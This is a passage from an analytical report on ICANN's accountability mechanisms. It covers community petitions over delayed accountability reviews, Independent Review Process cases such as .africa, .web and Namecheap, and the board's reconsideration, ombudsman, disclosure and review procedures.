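The GNSO's members were also annoyed. *Petition for an EC Request Reconsideration on the postponement of ATRT4* (Payne, 2025) contains their email discussion. Paul McGrady wrote that he felt "blindsided", because he thought the groups' leaders had agreed in Prague that June to work with the board on a bylaw change. He thought it was excessive to use the Empowered Community over what "boils down to a workflow issue". Tomslin Samme-Nlar of the noncommercial group thought a new review could make the backlog worse, since nobody could limit in advance what the review team would examine. His group wanted to suspend all the reviews for a single study of the review system, with the old obligations returning in full if the study missed its deadline. The registrars sympathised with ALAC but saw no need for a petition while talks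 continued.

Others defended the petition. Anne Aikman-Scalese argued that ALAC had faced a deadline to protect the community's rights while the board had offered no concrete proposal. The Intellectual Property Constituency also supported the petition, though it agreed with the petition's critics that the reviews were "deeply backlogged and inherently flawed". Payne wrote for the constituency that ICANN "cannot ignore its bylaws for the sake of convenience". The constituency saw the petition as a safeguard in case the promised repairs took too long, and suggested keeping it pending while the parties negotiated.

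One constituency could not secure the GNSO's vote alone, because that required a majority in each of the council's two houses. According to a motion before the GNSO Council (2025), which recorded each group's position, there was not enough support. The council postponed the motion until August, by which time the petition would have expired.

The country-code group refused outright to support ALAC's petition. *Decision whether to support ALAC Community Reconsideration Request* (Reynoso, 2025), a letter to ALAC's chair, Jonathan Zuck, described a "vicious cycle" in which each new review began before ICANN had dealt with the results of the last. Reynoso thanked ALAC for using its right to petition, but her council wanted the community to examine the whole system before starting another review. Murphy found no public statement from either the address group or the governments.

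### The 2026 veto attempt

In May 2026 the board adopted an amendment to the ordinary bylaws that gave the suspension of the reviews a legal basis. ALAC petitioned for a veto on 1 June. It calculated in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the amendment could delay the start of the next accountability review by up to 27 months. If the work then took a year, the team might not report until September 2029, nine years after the previous report. ALAC also objected that the board was changing a rule after failing to follow it, and that nothing guaranteed a new system of reviews at the end of the suspension. It accused ICANN of putting the next round of new domains, and the revenue from it, ahead of its obligations.

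The notice also claimed that the other four participants had dismissed the 2025 petition "without explanation". This is wrong about two of them. Zuck had received Reynoso's letter, which gave her group's reasons. ALAC's liaison to the GNSO had written to ALAC's mailing list about the GNSO Council's refusal and the alternative it preferred (Chew 2025, *Summary Report for GNSO Council 10 July 2025 meeting*).

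The complaint is stronger against the address group and the governments. They were free to let the petition lapse without replying, and Reynoso noted in her letter that the bylaws did not require her to reply either. The Empowered Community must publish its reasons if it vetoes a decision. But although its five groups are supposed to hold the board to account, nobody, including the petitioner, can require them to explain why they declined to act.

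The second petition failed even faster than the first. At a special meeting on 7 June, the country-code council considered its members' comments and declined to support the petition. The brief message in *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* (Reynoso, 2026) gave no reasons but promised a confirming letter. Two days later, the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) certified that no other participant had offered support within the seven days.

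The result is unsurprising given the 2025 discussion. The noncommercial group had proposed something close to a time-limited suspension, and leaders of several groups had discussed a similar idea in Prague, so ALAC was asking them to veto a version of their own idea. They may still have objected to the details, and the board should have publicly answered ALAC's calculation of a nine-year gap.

BTW Media described the petition as having failed at a "coalition gate" before the community could judge its merits together. Under the rules, however, a participant that supports a petition in the second stage can still abstain or object in the final vote, so it could support one just to make directors answer questions at a forum. No group did so in either case, perhaps because support at that stage looks like agreement. If one participant could call a forum by itself, while the veto kept its higher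 threshold, a minority could question directors without being able to block their decisions.

### Do unused powers deter?

The strongest defence of an unused power is that its existence improves the board's conduct. Drazek, Carter and colleagues (2022) made a version of this argument in *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency*, writing that the existence of the Empowered Community had encouraged constructive engagement between the board, the staff and the community. They also wrote that the community had not yet been concerned enough to exercise any of its listed powers, which they took as a tribute to the care that went into the reforms.

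By 2022, no one had attempted a veto, a removal or a community complaint. But the community had used its power to approve changes to the Fundamental Bylaws in 2017, which is on the paper's own list, and it had been formally appointing directors. The claim that nobody had used any of the powers is therefore false as written, though it is defensible if it refers only to powers used against the board's wishes.

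The authors were also judging their own work. Keith Drazek's employer, Verisign, had contracts with ICANN and therefore had an interest in the system's reputation. Mueller's co-authorship makes the paper somewhat more credible, because he had harshly criticised ICANN before the reforms.

The absence of vetoes has several possible explanations. The board may have avoided bad decisions because it feared a veto. The groups may have been content, or they may have been unhappy but unable to form a coalition. The powers may also have been irrelevant to the decisions people cared about most. When ICANN refused to approve the sale of the .org registry in 2020, for example, the decisive outside pressure came from California's attorney general. The disputes since 2022 help distinguish between these explanations.

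The Grant Program dispute suggests that the community's powers deter the board, at least when the board needs consent. The board abandoned a draft after the groups signalled that they might reject it, and the replacement met their main objection. The dispute over reviews is evidence against deterrence. The board openly missed a deadline in its own bylaws, then extended the delay indefinitely, without first seeking an amendment. It had consulted the groups before the first postponement, and three of the five that responded were in favour, so it had reason to think they were unlikely to unite against it. The board may have consulted them because it feared united opposition, but a minority's objections did not make it keep to the schedule.

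The difference between approval and veto explains much of this record. To change a Fundamental Bylaw, the board must find three supporters, so it has to negotiate with groups that might otherwise ignore the proposal. But the board needs no one's consent to leave something undone, and its critics must then find the supporters. For a body that might ignore its obligations, requiring the community's agreement to suspend them would be stronger than giving the community a right to protest afterwards. Someone would also need to be able to enforce that requirement without first assembling a coalition.

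## Independent review by outside arbitrators

The Independent Review Process (IRP) lets an affected company or person, acting alone, ask outside arbitrators to rule that ICANN broke its articles of incorporation or bylaws. Claimants have often won, but several winners never got the domain or contract term they sought.

### Who may bring a case

The bylaws open the process to any person, group or organisation whose injury is "directly and causally connected to the alleged violation". The Empowered Community counts as affected by everything ICANN does, so it does not have to prove harm.

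The 2016 reforms greatly widened the process, as ICANN's (2016) marked-up comparison of the old and new rules shows. Claimants could previously challenge only the board, but now they can also challenge individual directors, officers and staff, and complain about a failure to act. They can contest ICANN's response to advice from one of its committees, its reliance on an expert panel, or its refusal to release documents. PTI's direct customers can complain about its service if mediation fails.

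Independent review still does not cover decisions about country domains, number allocations and protocol parameters. The bylaws also bar claimants from arguing that registry contracts in force on 1 October 2016, or their renewals, exceed ICANN's mission. Claimants can still argue that ICANN broke some other rule when it agreed to them.

Claimants rely mostly on ICANN's promises about its conduct. ICANN must operate openly "to the maximum extent feasible" and apply its documented policies consistently, neutrally, objectively and fairly. It must also give at least 21 days' public notice and take comments before its board adopts a policy that substantially affects the internet or third parties.

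### From talks to a ruling

Most disputes begin with the Cooperative Engagement Process, in which ICANN and the claimant try to settle or narrow the disagreement. The talks are voluntary, but a claimant that does not take part in good faith and then loses the arbitration must pay ICANN's reasonable legal fees. ICANN faces no equivalent penalty if it does not take part in good faith.

If the talks fail, the claimant files its case with the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), the arbitration body that administers the process. Each side chooses one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. Under the bylaws, all three should come from a standing panel of trained specialists, but ICANN had no such panel until 2024.

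A claimant can ask for an emergency order to stop ICANN from acting while the case is pending. The claimant must show that without the order it would suffer harm that could not be remedied later, that its case raises serious questions or is likely to succeed, and that the balance of hardship is decidedly in its favour.

Under the old rules, arbitrators asked only whether the board had been free of conflicts of interest, had gathered a reasonable amount of information, and had used independent judgment. They now examine the dispute afresh, make their own findings of fact and follow earlier IRP rulings. The one large exception is for claims that arise from the board's fiduciary duties, where arbitrators may not replace a decision that falls "within the realm of reasonable business judgment".

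Nobody has settled how broad that exception is. ICANN (2023) argued in a later case that its directors are exercising fiduciary duties whenever they act as the board. If that is right, the exception would cover every board decision, and the fresh examination introduced in 2016 would apply mainly to staff. The case ended before the arbitrators ruled on this argument.

### What arbitrators can order

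The arbitrators can declare that ICANN broke its rules and recommend that it suspend a decision, or take some interim step, until the board has considered their ruling. The bylaws do not list any power to cancel a contract, award a domain or give the board a deadline for a new decision.

The 2016 reforms gave rulings more legal force. A ruling is now the result of binding arbitration, so a court can enforce it without hearing the dispute again. The board must state publicly whether it will comply, and the claimant can sue if it refuses. But the reforms left the list of remedies almost unchanged, so the part that became binding was the finding that ICANN had broken a rule.

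They also made ICANN responsible for the administrative costs. Before, the losing side paid the ICDR's costs in most cases. Each side pays its own lawyers unless the arbitrators find the loser's claim or defence frivolous or abusive. Legal fees are the main obstacle for everyone except the Empowered Community, whose costs ICANN covers. Sophia Bekele, who founded the claimant in the .africa case, puts these fees in the millions of dollars.

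### .africa

DotConnectAfrica Trust (DCA) and a South African registry, ZACR, applied to run .africa in 2012. The African Union backed ZACR. In 2013 ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee objected to DCA's application, and the board stopped processing it. DCA began an Independent Review Process (IRP) that October.

The old bylaws told arbitrators to work by email where possible. If they held a hearing, the parties could only present arguments, and witnesses had to give their evidence in writing. In April 2015 the arbitrators overruled this limit, saying it "unduly and improperly restricts" independent review, as Domain Mondo (2015) reported. They had already decided that their rulings would bind ICANN, although the old bylaws did not clearly say so.

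In July 2015 the arbitrators ruled for DotConnectAfrica (DCA) because ICANN's board had accepted the governments' objection without looking into the reasons for it. They recommended that ICANN keep .africa out of the root zone and let DCA's application continue. ICANN resumed the evaluation, then rejected the application because DCA had not shown enough support from African governments.

DCA sued ICANN in California in 2016. While the lawsuit continued, ICANN added .africa to the root zone in 2017, with ZACR as its registry. The courts never tried DCA's main claims because of judicial estoppel, which stops a party from winning one case with an argument and then taking the opposite position in another. DCA had told the arbitrators that it had given up its right to sue and that the IRP was its only forum. In 2019 a Los Angeles judge held that DCA could not go to court after taking that position,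 and an appeal court agreed in 2021.

In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Bekele objects that her lawyers had told the arbitrators the truth. She also alleges that documents from the arbitration revealed misconduct by ICANN's staff, but no court has examined this allegation. The judges had a reason for their decision, since DCA's argument had helped it obtain a fuller procedure from the arbitrators. However, ICANN had required the waiver as a condition for accepting applications, and DCA lost the chance to have a court decide its claims because it had described that condition accurately.

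### Dot Registry

Dot Registry applied for .inc, .llc and .llp, which stand for types of American company. It asked for "community" status, which would have given it priority over rival applicants without an auction. Outside evaluators denied the request, and a committee of ICANN's board rejected Dot Registry's complaints about the evaluators.

In July 2016 the arbitrators ruled for Dot Registry by two votes to one. The majority found that the committee should have checked whether ICANN's staff and the evaluators had treated the company fairly, but had not. ICANN had to pay about $235,000 in costs. Bekele concludes that "winning meant nothing" for Dot Registry, which still did not receive priority for any of the domains.

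The arbitrators found that nobody had properly checked the decision to refuse Dot Registry community status. They did not decide that Dot Registry deserved that status, and a proper check could have led to the same result.

### .web: the secret bid

Some in the domain business thought .web was the new domain best placed to compete with .com. Seven companies applied for it in 2012, including Afilias, a Google subsidiary and a small company called Nu Dotco. Verisign, which runs .com, did not apply, but in August 2015 it secretly agreed to pay for Nu Dotco's bid. In return, Nu Dotco would later transfer the .web contract to Verisign if ICANN consented.

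Applicants for the same domain usually held a private auction, in which the losers shared the winner's money. Nu Dotco refused to join one, although a rival had promised it at least $17 million if it lost, according to Domain Name Wire (2026). Another applicant, Ruby Glen, suspected that someone else had taken control of Nu Dotco. ICANN asked Nu Dotco whether anything in its application had changed, and Nu Dotco said no.

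ICANN therefore held its own auction in July 2016. Nu Dotco bid $142 million and paid $135 million, the amount of Afilias's highest bid. A few days later Verisign disclosed that it had supplied the money.

Ruby Glen had already sued ICANN, but a federal court dismissed the case that November because every applicant had promised not to take ICANN to court. An appeals court upheld the dismissal. Applicants for .hotel lost a lawsuit over the same promise in 2023, as Murphy reported. Arbitration was the only real way left to challenge the auction.

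Afilias had asked ICANN to investigate. In August 2016 ICANN's lawyers obtained the secret agreement from Verisign's lawyers, together with a defence of it, and showed neither document to Afilias. ICANN then sent a questionnaire to Afilias, Ruby Glen, Nu Dotco and Verisign, but only Nu Dotco and Verisign knew what the agreement contained. In November the board privately decided to take no action while another complaint about .web was pending, and did not tell Afilias. The US Justice Department investigated the effect on competition and closed the case in January 2018 without taking action. In June 2018 ICANN's staff moved towards signing a contract with Nu Dotco, although nobody at ICANN had decided whether its agreement with Verisign broke the rules.

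### .web: the ruling of 2021

Afilias filed its case in November 2018, after several months of talks. While the talks were going on, ICANN adopted a rule that let outsiders with a material interest take part in an IRP, and Verisign and Nu Dotco used it to join the case. Altanovo's *Request for Independent Review Process* (2023) alleges that a Verisign employee, who chaired the committee revising the rules, had pushed the change through with support from ICANN's lawyers. (Altanovo is the name Afilias's .web company took in December 2020.)

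The arbitrators heard the case over nine days in August 2020 and ruled on 20 May 2021. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, called the case the "first test" of the process since the 2016 reforms, according to ICANN. The arbitrators found that the staff had broken the bylaws by moving towards a contract without first deciding whether the secret agreement was allowed, and that the board had broken them by allowing this. They also found that ICANN had treated Afilias unfairly by failing to mention the board's decision to wait.

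The arbitrators refused Afilias's request to disqualify Nu Dotco and make ICANN offer Afilias the domain. They wrote that ICANN had the "requisite knowledge, expertise, and experience" to judge the agreement first, and recommended that it do so before going any further with .web.

ICANN's *Consideration of Final Declaration in the Afilias Domains No. 3 Limited* (2022) records that ICANN owed Afilias $450,000 for legal fees from the emergency stage and $479,458 for its share of the arbitration costs. Afilias then asked the arbitrators for an additional decision and an interpretation. They rejected the request as frivolous and ordered Afilias to pay ICANN $236,884. Afilias recovered about $693,000 net from an arbitration that its law firm, Dechert, said cost millions.

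### .web: the board's answer and the settlement

The board decided the question on 30 April 2023, almost two years after the ruling. It first sent the matter to a committee, which took written arguments and expert reports from both sides and met several times to discuss them.

The board then concluded that Nu Dotco had broken no rule. The agreement fell into "a gray area" because nothing in the applicants' guidebook or the auction rules dealt directly with such arrangements. The guidebook prohibited an applicant from transferring its rights in an application, but the board reasoned that Nu Dotco had remained the applicant throughout and had promised only to transfer a future contract. ICANN had approved many transfers of that kind, and it had no way to know how many of the companies involved had also made a deal in advance. Altanovo replied that Verisign had controlled every important decision,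 including the bids, so Nu Dotco was an applicant in name only.

The board admitted that both sides had plausible arguments. It told staff to write clearer disclosure rules for the next round of new domains, so Afilias's complaint may have helped future bidders.

Altanovo reopened talks within a day of the decision's publication and filed a new case in July 2023. Verisign complained in CircleID (2023) that Altanovo's claims had already delayed .web by more than six years. In February 2025 the parties in the new case were still arguing over the rule that let Verisign take part (Altanovo, 2025).

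Altanovo withdrew its case in July 2026, before any ruling. On 22 July, Verisign (2026) announced that .web had entered the root zone under its management, after a "successful resolution of all previous disputes" on confidential terms. Murphy inferred in Domain Incite's *web could be a huge payday for Verisign* that Verisign had paid Altanovo to drop the case, and Domain Name Wire thought this was possible. Neither company has confirmed a payment.

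If Verisign did pay, the IRP gave Altanovo the power to delay a rival until the rival paid it to settle. Such a payment would compensate one bidder without helping internet users, and the settlement left users without an independent answer on whether the dominant registry may bid in secret through another company.

### Namecheap

The dispute with Namecheap, a registrar, was about the prices registries charge for domain names. Until 2019, ICANN's contracts for .org and .info capped price increases at 10% a year. ICANN removed the caps when it renewed the contracts that year, despite strong public opposition, and Namecheap filed an IRP in February 2020.

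The arbitrators issued a 171-page ruling in December 2022. According to BTW Media's summary, they found that ICANN had been too secretive, that its board should have made a formal decision, and that the process had not been properly directed to the global public interest. They did not find that the bylaws required price caps. They said they had no power to annul the signed contracts or restore the old terms. They instead recommended, among other steps, that ICANN commission an economist, decide whether caps were needed and, if so, approach the registries about bringing them back.

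ICANN had not finished acting on these recommendations when Namecheap sued it in Los Angeles in January 2024. ICANN's lawyers argued that Namecheap wanted to "convert recommendations into requirements". Meanwhile, the economist advised that regulators should control prices only where a company has substantial and lasting market power. According to a board briefing by ICANN (2024), the economist found that .org and .info had no such power. The board voted in November 2024 to keep the contracts without price caps.

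The court confirmed the arbitrators' ruling on 18 February 2025, which made it an enforceable judgment. Namecheap then asked the court to order ICANN to seek "some form of price control" from the registries (Namecheap, 2025). The judge refused that summer. Namecheap's own evidence showed that ICANN had considered the recommendations, so "there is nothing for this Court to enforce" (ruling quoted in Domain Incite).

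Namecheap had started another IRP in September 2024, arguing that ICANN had failed to repair the original breach. It dropped the case in November 2025, with each side paying its own costs. According to *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* (Murphy, 2026), the company kept the right to file again.

The loss of the price caps has so far cost buyers little. The nonprofit that runs .org has not raised its price since 2019. The price of .info rose from $10.84 to $19 in six annual steps, slightly less than the $19.20 that six increases of 10% would have allowed under the old limit. But buyers are no longer protected against a larger increase later.

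### The record

By September 2024, claimants had filed more than 20 cases in 16 years, and ICANN's record in them was "not great", according to Domain Incite. The cases described here lasted far longer than the bylaws' six-month target.

| Case | Filing to ruling or withdrawal | Outcome | Costs, where known | Practical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .africa | 2013–2015, 21 months | Claimant won | ICANN paid the arbitration costs | New evaluation, which DCA failed; ZACR runs .africa |
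| Dot Registry | 2014–2016, 22 months | Claimant won, 2–1 | ICANN paid about $235,000 | No priority for .inc, .llc or .llp |
| .web (Afilias) | 2018–2021, 30 months | Claimant won | ICANN paid $929,458; Afilias paid $236,884 | Board reviewed the secret agreement and allowed it |
| .web (Altanovo) | 2023–2026, 36 months | Withdrawn | Settlement terms confidential | Verisign runs .web |
| Namecheap, 2020 case | 2020–2022, 34 months | Claimant won | – | Economist's study and board vote; no caps |
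| Namecheap, 2024 case | 2024–2025, 15 months | Withdrawn | Each side paid its own | No caps |

Bekele also lists a case over .persiangulf as a failure, but her account cannot be right. She has probably combined two disputes, so it is not reliable evidence about either. She writes that the case ended in January 2026, after eleven years and more than $274,000 in panel fees, when it emerged that the claimant, a Bahraini company, had been dissolved since 2018. The claimant over .persiangulf was the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six Arab governments that objected to the name and won its case in 2016. Her description fits GCCIX, a Bahraini company that applied for .gcc and brought a separate IRP.

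### The standing panel

ICANN's bylaws called for a standing panel of arbitrators before the 2016 reforms. A permanent group would learn how ICANN works and save parties time finding arbitrators for each case. The 2016 text also let parties appeal any ruling to the full panel within 60 days.

For years the panel did not exist, so no one could appeal to it. When the three arbitrators declined to disqualify Nu Dotco in 2021, Afilias had no higher body to ask, so it went back to the same arbitrators, who fined it for trying to reargue the case.

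The delay had several causes. ICANN's committees had to agree on a selection process, and volunteers then had to interview the candidates. A presentation by ICANN (2019) lists other work that the volunteers had not finished, including rules for appeals, the cooperative talks and the removal of arbitrators. The board approved twelve people in January 2024, and ICANN named them that September. They are mostly lawyers and law professors with long experience of arbitration. One is African and the others are North American or European, so no one on the panel is from Asia or Latin America.

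The arbitrators have some protection from ICANN, which pays them. They serve fixed five-year terms, and ICANN can remove them only for causes such as corruption or fraud. ICANN's board confirms appointments but may not unreasonably refuse a candidate the community nominates. It did reject a thirteenth nominee as ineligible and gave no public reason.

The rules of procedure are less independent. The Interim Supplementary Procedures date from October 2018. In early 2024 a group of staff and volunteers was preparing revisions for public comment, but Jones Day, the law firm that defends ICANN in IRP cases, was to write the legal text. In January 2025 a change to the bylaws excluded decisions on grants from the IRP.

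The standing panel may shorten cases, but it has no wider powers than earlier arbitrators had. A claimant with Afilias's complaint could now appeal, but the appeal panel would have the same few remedies available.

### Should arbitrators be able to award the prize?

Bekele argues that ICANN answers every complaint about a missing remedy by pointing to another procedure, which she calls "obfuscation by repetition" in *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* (CircleID, September 2026). She has an obvious interest in the question, but ICANN did tell DCA to use the IRP again when DCA went to court. It also told the arbitrators that they could not give Altanovo the domain when Altanovo used the IRP again.

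Her wider claim, that winners get nothing, has exceptions. ICM Registry won the first IRP ruling in 2010, when rulings were only advisory, and ICANN approved its domain, .xxx, the following year. Amazon later received .amazon after winning its case. Neither company had a rival applicant, so ICANN could approve their domains without taking them from anyone else. In the .africa, .web and Dot Registry disputes, other applicants wanted the same domains, and in the Namecheap dispute, the registries already held signed contracts. These are only a few cases, but whether a third party had a stake in the outcome seems to explain the missing remedies better than whether the ruling was binding.

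The dispute over .WEB best shows why arbitrators should not award domains. An Independent Review Process panel reviews ICANN's conduct. Proof that ICANN skipped a step does not show which applicant would have won if it had followed its rules, and the arbitrators may know little about the applicants' technical and financial fitness. Nu Dotco had paid $135 million at auction, and an order in favour of Afilias would have taken the domain from Nu Dotco before ICANN had ruled on Nu Dotco's conduct.

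Some defenders want to restrict the process further. Becky Burr, an ICANN director, complained in 2024 that a losing bidder for an ordinary engineering contract could bring an IRP. Verisign's complaint about delay is also partly justified, because a losing bidder can hold up a domain for years at a cost that is small compared with the domain's value. But ICANN caused much of the delay over .web by leaving the central question undecided for almost seven years after the auction.

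Arbitrators could have stronger powers without choosing winners. Courts that review government agencies often cancel an unlawful decision and send it back to the agency for a new one. IRP arbitrators could do the same if the bylaws let them issue binding orders that cancel a decision, set a deadline for the new one and keep everything as it was until then. They could also keep the case open, so that the same arbitrators, who already knew the evidence, would hear any challenge to the new decision. With those powers, the 2021 arbitrators could have given the board a few months to rule on Verisign's agreement and then reviewed its ruling. Altanovo would not have needed a new case that ran for three years without a ruling.

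Namecheap would have gained less, since the board could have followed the correct procedure and still refused to restore the caps. But the old caps could have stayed in force in the meantime, which would have given ICANN a reason to hurry. This would have worked only if Namecheap had obtained an order before ICANN signed the new contracts. Once the registries had signed, cancelling the new terms would have punished them for ICANN's mistake.

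## Complaints to the board, disclosure and periodic reviews

A case before outside arbitrators can cost millions of dollars. People with less money can ask ICANN's board to reconsider a decision, complain to the ombudsman or request internal documents. Community teams are also responsible for reviewing ICANN every few years, even if nobody has complained. These checks depend on ICANN's cooperation, because its board and staff decide the requests, hold the documents and convene the reviewers.

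### Reconsideration Requests

Under ICANN's bylaws, anyone materially affected by something the board or staff did, or failed to do, can file a Reconsideration Request. The requester must argue that ICANN contradicted its own mission, commitments or policies, that it overlooked important information, or that it relied on information that was false. The request then goes through five steps:

1. **Filing, 30 days.** The time usually runs from the day ICANN publishes a board decision, or from the day the requester learns of a staff action.
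2. **Screening.** A committee of directors, the Board Accountability Mechanisms Committee, can dismiss a request that is frivolous or does not meet the filing requirements.
3. **Ombudsman's evaluation, 15 days.** If the request survives, the ombudsman sends the committee an assessment of its merits.
4. **Recommendation, normally 30 days.** The committee can investigate and ask the staff for their views before it advises the board. The requester then has 15 days to reply, but cannot add new evidence.
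5. **Board vote.** The board should vote within 135 days of receiving the request. It does not have to follow the committee's advice.

The procedure is best suited to honest mistakes, such as a document that nobody read. It is much less effective against the board's deliberate decisions, because the directors who made them also vote on the request. The committee's scrutiny of staff has also been poor at times, as the arbitrators found in the Dot Registry case.

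The requirement to show harm is another obstacle. It screens out people with no stake in a decision, but it also blocks complaints about breaches whose harm is slight and widely shared. The Intellectual Property Constituency's complaint about the Grant Program failed for this reason.

### The ombudsman

Under ICANN's bylaws, the ombudsman can see the organization's records when investigating a complaint of unfair treatment, but cannot overturn a decision and has to rely on persuasion.

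The board appoints the ombudsman for an initial two-year term, decides whether to renew the appointment, and sets the office's budget. Dismissing the ombudsman takes a vote of three quarters of the whole board, which protects an ombudsman whom only a few directors oppose. But the board can remove an ombudsman more easily by letting the term run out.

The office's two roles also conflict. An ombudsman who has taken a position on a dispute must stay out of any later Reconsideration Request about it, and the committee then proceeds without an evaluation. A person who first takes a dispute to the ombudsman informally can therefore lose the only assessment of their formal request by someone who is not a director.

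### Requests for documents

Anyone can ask for unpublished documents under ICANN's Documentary Information Disclosure Policy, and ICANN normally has 30 days to answer. It does not have to create or compile a document that does not already exist. It can also refuse on several grounds, which include:

- confidential information from governments;
- internal deliberations and drafts;
- trade secrets and other commercial information from companies;
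- legal advice;
- personal and personnel records;
- information that could endanger the security of the internet;
- requests that are unreasonable or excessively burdensome.

ICANN may release a document that falls under an exception if it decides that the public interest outweighs the harm. A person who disagrees with the decision can first appeal to ICANN's own directors by filing a Reconsideration Request, and can then go to arbitration.

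These exceptions cover much of what a critic would most want to see. A critic would need the staff's advice and the directors' discussions to learn why the board made a decision, and both are internal deliberations. In the .web dispute, the crucial document was a private contract.

An earlier review team tried to reduce the secrecy by recommending a single published policy on redactions (the passages ICANN blacks out) and regular checks on whether old redactions were still necessary. In *Implementation of ATRT2 Recommendations*, ICANN marked the recommendation as implemented. Regular checks would be an improvement, since the reason for secrecy often disappears once a negotiation ends, but ICANN would still judge its own redactions.

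### The four Specific Reviews

The bylaws require four Specific Reviews, which can deal with problems that no individual complaint would reach. The dates of the latest reports come from ALAC's 2026 veto petition, and the last column shows what a working group proposed in November 2026.

| Review | What the team examines | Latest report | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability and transparency | How well ICANN takes in public views and answers for its decisions | May 2020 | A broader review every five years |
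| Security, stability and resiliency | ICANN's work to keep the DNS safe and running | January 2021 | Part of the accountability review |
| Registration data | The service that holds data on domain holders | September 2019 | Part of the accountability review |
| Competition and consumer trust | The effects of new top-level domains | 2018 | One review of the 2026 round of new domains |

In ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2025), the board credited 15 years of reviews with improving public comment procedures and leading it to publish its briefing papers and the reasons for its decisions. These papers and reasons give outsiders some of the information that the disclosure policy lets ICANN withhold.

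The bylaws also require Organizational Reviews, in which outside examiners assess individual ICANN groups. The board postponed those in 2021 and 2022 with the support of the groups concerned. The bylaws expressly allow this, requiring the reviews every five years "based on feasibility as determined by the Board". The rule for the accountability review has no such exception.

### How the accountability review fell behind

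The third Accountability and Transparency Review Team (ATRT3) convened on 20 December 2018. The next team had to convene within five years, by 20 December 2023, but ICANN scheduled it for 2024. On 29 April 2024, four months after the deadline, the board postponed the review "for a limited time not to exceed twelve months". On 19 May 2025, almost three weeks after the twelve months had run out, the board postponed the review again and set no new date.

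The delay also held up two other reviews, one on security and one on registration data. ATRT3 had left their future for the next team to decide, so ICANN did not start either review without that team in place.

Twelve days after the second postponement, former members of the third team and their supporters in ALAC argued against it in the ATRT3 Implementation Shepherds' *Reconsideration Request* (2025). They asked the board to convene the fourth team immediately. They were right about the deadline but misdescribed the board's decision. They wrote that the accountability review would have to wait for the first cycle of a new self-assessment programme. The board had set that condition only for the Organizational Reviews, and had made the accountability review wait for a community discussion with no fixed end.

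The requesters also described the harm as a loss to the community and the public interest, which left their request open to the objection that had defeated the Intellectual Property Constituency. ALAC also turned to the Empowered Community, which does not have to prove harm, but neither of its petitions gained a second supporter.

### The Pilot Holistic Review and the backlog

ATRT3 had wanted to replace the separate Organizational Reviews with a Continuous Improvement Program, under which each group would assess itself, and a Holistic Review of how the groups worked together and whether they still served their purpose. The board started a pilot of the Holistic Review on 29 April 2024, the same day it first postponed the accountability review.

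The pilot's team had to design a way to check the groups' self-assessments while another team was still writing the framework for them. The pilot's leaders reported this problem in February 2025, and in March they suggested splitting the work in two. The board ended the pilot that May. According to ALAC, it was the only comprehensive review of ICANN in more than two decades.

In 2024 the board postponed the accountability review partly so that the pilots could make progress. In 2025 it cancelled one of the pilots and postponed the review again, which weakens its explanation for the delay.

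The board also wanted to finish carrying out earlier recommendations before asking for more. In May 2025 ICANN was still working on seven of ATRT3's recommendations, five years after the team's report. ALAC complained that some accepted recommendations from the 2018 competition review were also unfinished. A status report by ICANN (2024) tracked recommendations that staff had yet to complete, some that had not yet been prioritized, and some that the board had yet to consider.

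Money for carrying out community recommendations may become harder to get. ICANN had a special fund for this, but in May 2026 the board opened it to other projects, such as technology upgrades and security improvements, according to CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures*. The unfinished recommendations now have to compete with those projects for funding.

### Was the board right to wait?

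The board's best argument is that the reviews had become too much for the volunteers who carry them out. ICANN had consulted the community about overlapping reviews as early as 2018. By 2025 the self-assessment programme, the Holistic Review and the accountability review would have needed many of the same people at the same time to study related questions. The registries and the country-code group both wanted to reconsider the purpose of reviews before starting another. On the favourable view, as Murphy summed it up, the delay was a sensible escape from "endless navel-gazing".

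The evidence of overload is convincing because it comes from groups with different interests, including the noncommercial users, who rarely defend the board. It justifies changing the schedule but does not explain why the board waited until February 2026, more than two years after the deadline, to propose changing the rule it was breaking. The board acknowledged a "continued variance from the Bylaws' mandated timing" and said it did not take this lightly, but it faced no consequences.

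The board also cited disagreement among the groups as a reason to wait, since ALAC wanted all the reviews to continue. But the bylaws required the review whether or not the groups agreed. If disagreement can stop a compulsory review, any group that does not want one can help prevent it by disagreeing.

The critics' objection to the backlog argument is even stronger, because if ICANN is slow to carry out recommendations, an accountability review should investigate the delay. Under the board's reasoning, the slower ICANN works, the longer it can put off that investigation. A small team told to examine only the unfinished recommendations would have added less work and kept some outside scrutiny, although one noncommercial representative had doubted that anyone could hold a review team to a narrow scope.

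### The 2026 pause

The amendment that ALAC tried to veto in June 2026 put a time limit on the open-ended delay. Under the board's first proposal, ICANN's duty to start Specific Reviews would pause for 12 months, extendable to at most 24 if work on a new system was progressing. If no new system emerged, an accountability review would have to start within 90 days of the end of the pause, and the other reviews would follow at intervals.

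ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) lists comments on the proposal from five groups and eight individuals. The registries, the registrars and the committee for the root server operators supported it. The noncommercial group accepted it only as an exception and did not want such suspensions to become normal. ICANN described the amendment as a way to come "back into Bylaws compliance", which amounts to admitting that it had been in breach.

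ALAC asked for tighter conditions. It wanted the pause to count from September 2025, when the board had approved the working group's charter, which would have made the latest possible end date about eight months earlier. It also wanted any extension to require consensus among ICANN's groups, but ICANN planned to keep the draft's requirement of a majority. ICANN promised to report progress regularly and publish its reasons for any extension, and it expected to drop a ground for extension that ALAC had questioned. ALAC's later complaint that "few, if any" of its recommendations had survived was therefore harsh, though it lost on the points that mattered most to the timetable.

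ALAC calculated that the fourth accountability review might not start until about September 2028. That would be almost ten years after the third team convened and nearly five years past the deadline. The pause improved on the 2025 decision by setting an outer limit. But the board had also set a limit in 2024, and neither limit carries a penalty if ICANN misses it.

### A new system of reviews

The Review of Reviews Cross Community Group, the working group designing the replacement, has members from ICANN's supporting organisations and advisory committees, its board and its staff. The group's first draft, ICANN's *Review of Reviews Draft Report* (June 2026), proposed taking the power to postpone the accountability review away from the board. A new scoping committee would have to give reasons and a new date, and at least five of ICANN's seven supporting organisations and advisory committees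 would have to agree. A second postponement would need six to agree. The first could last at most 18 months and the second at most 12, and a third would not be allowed.

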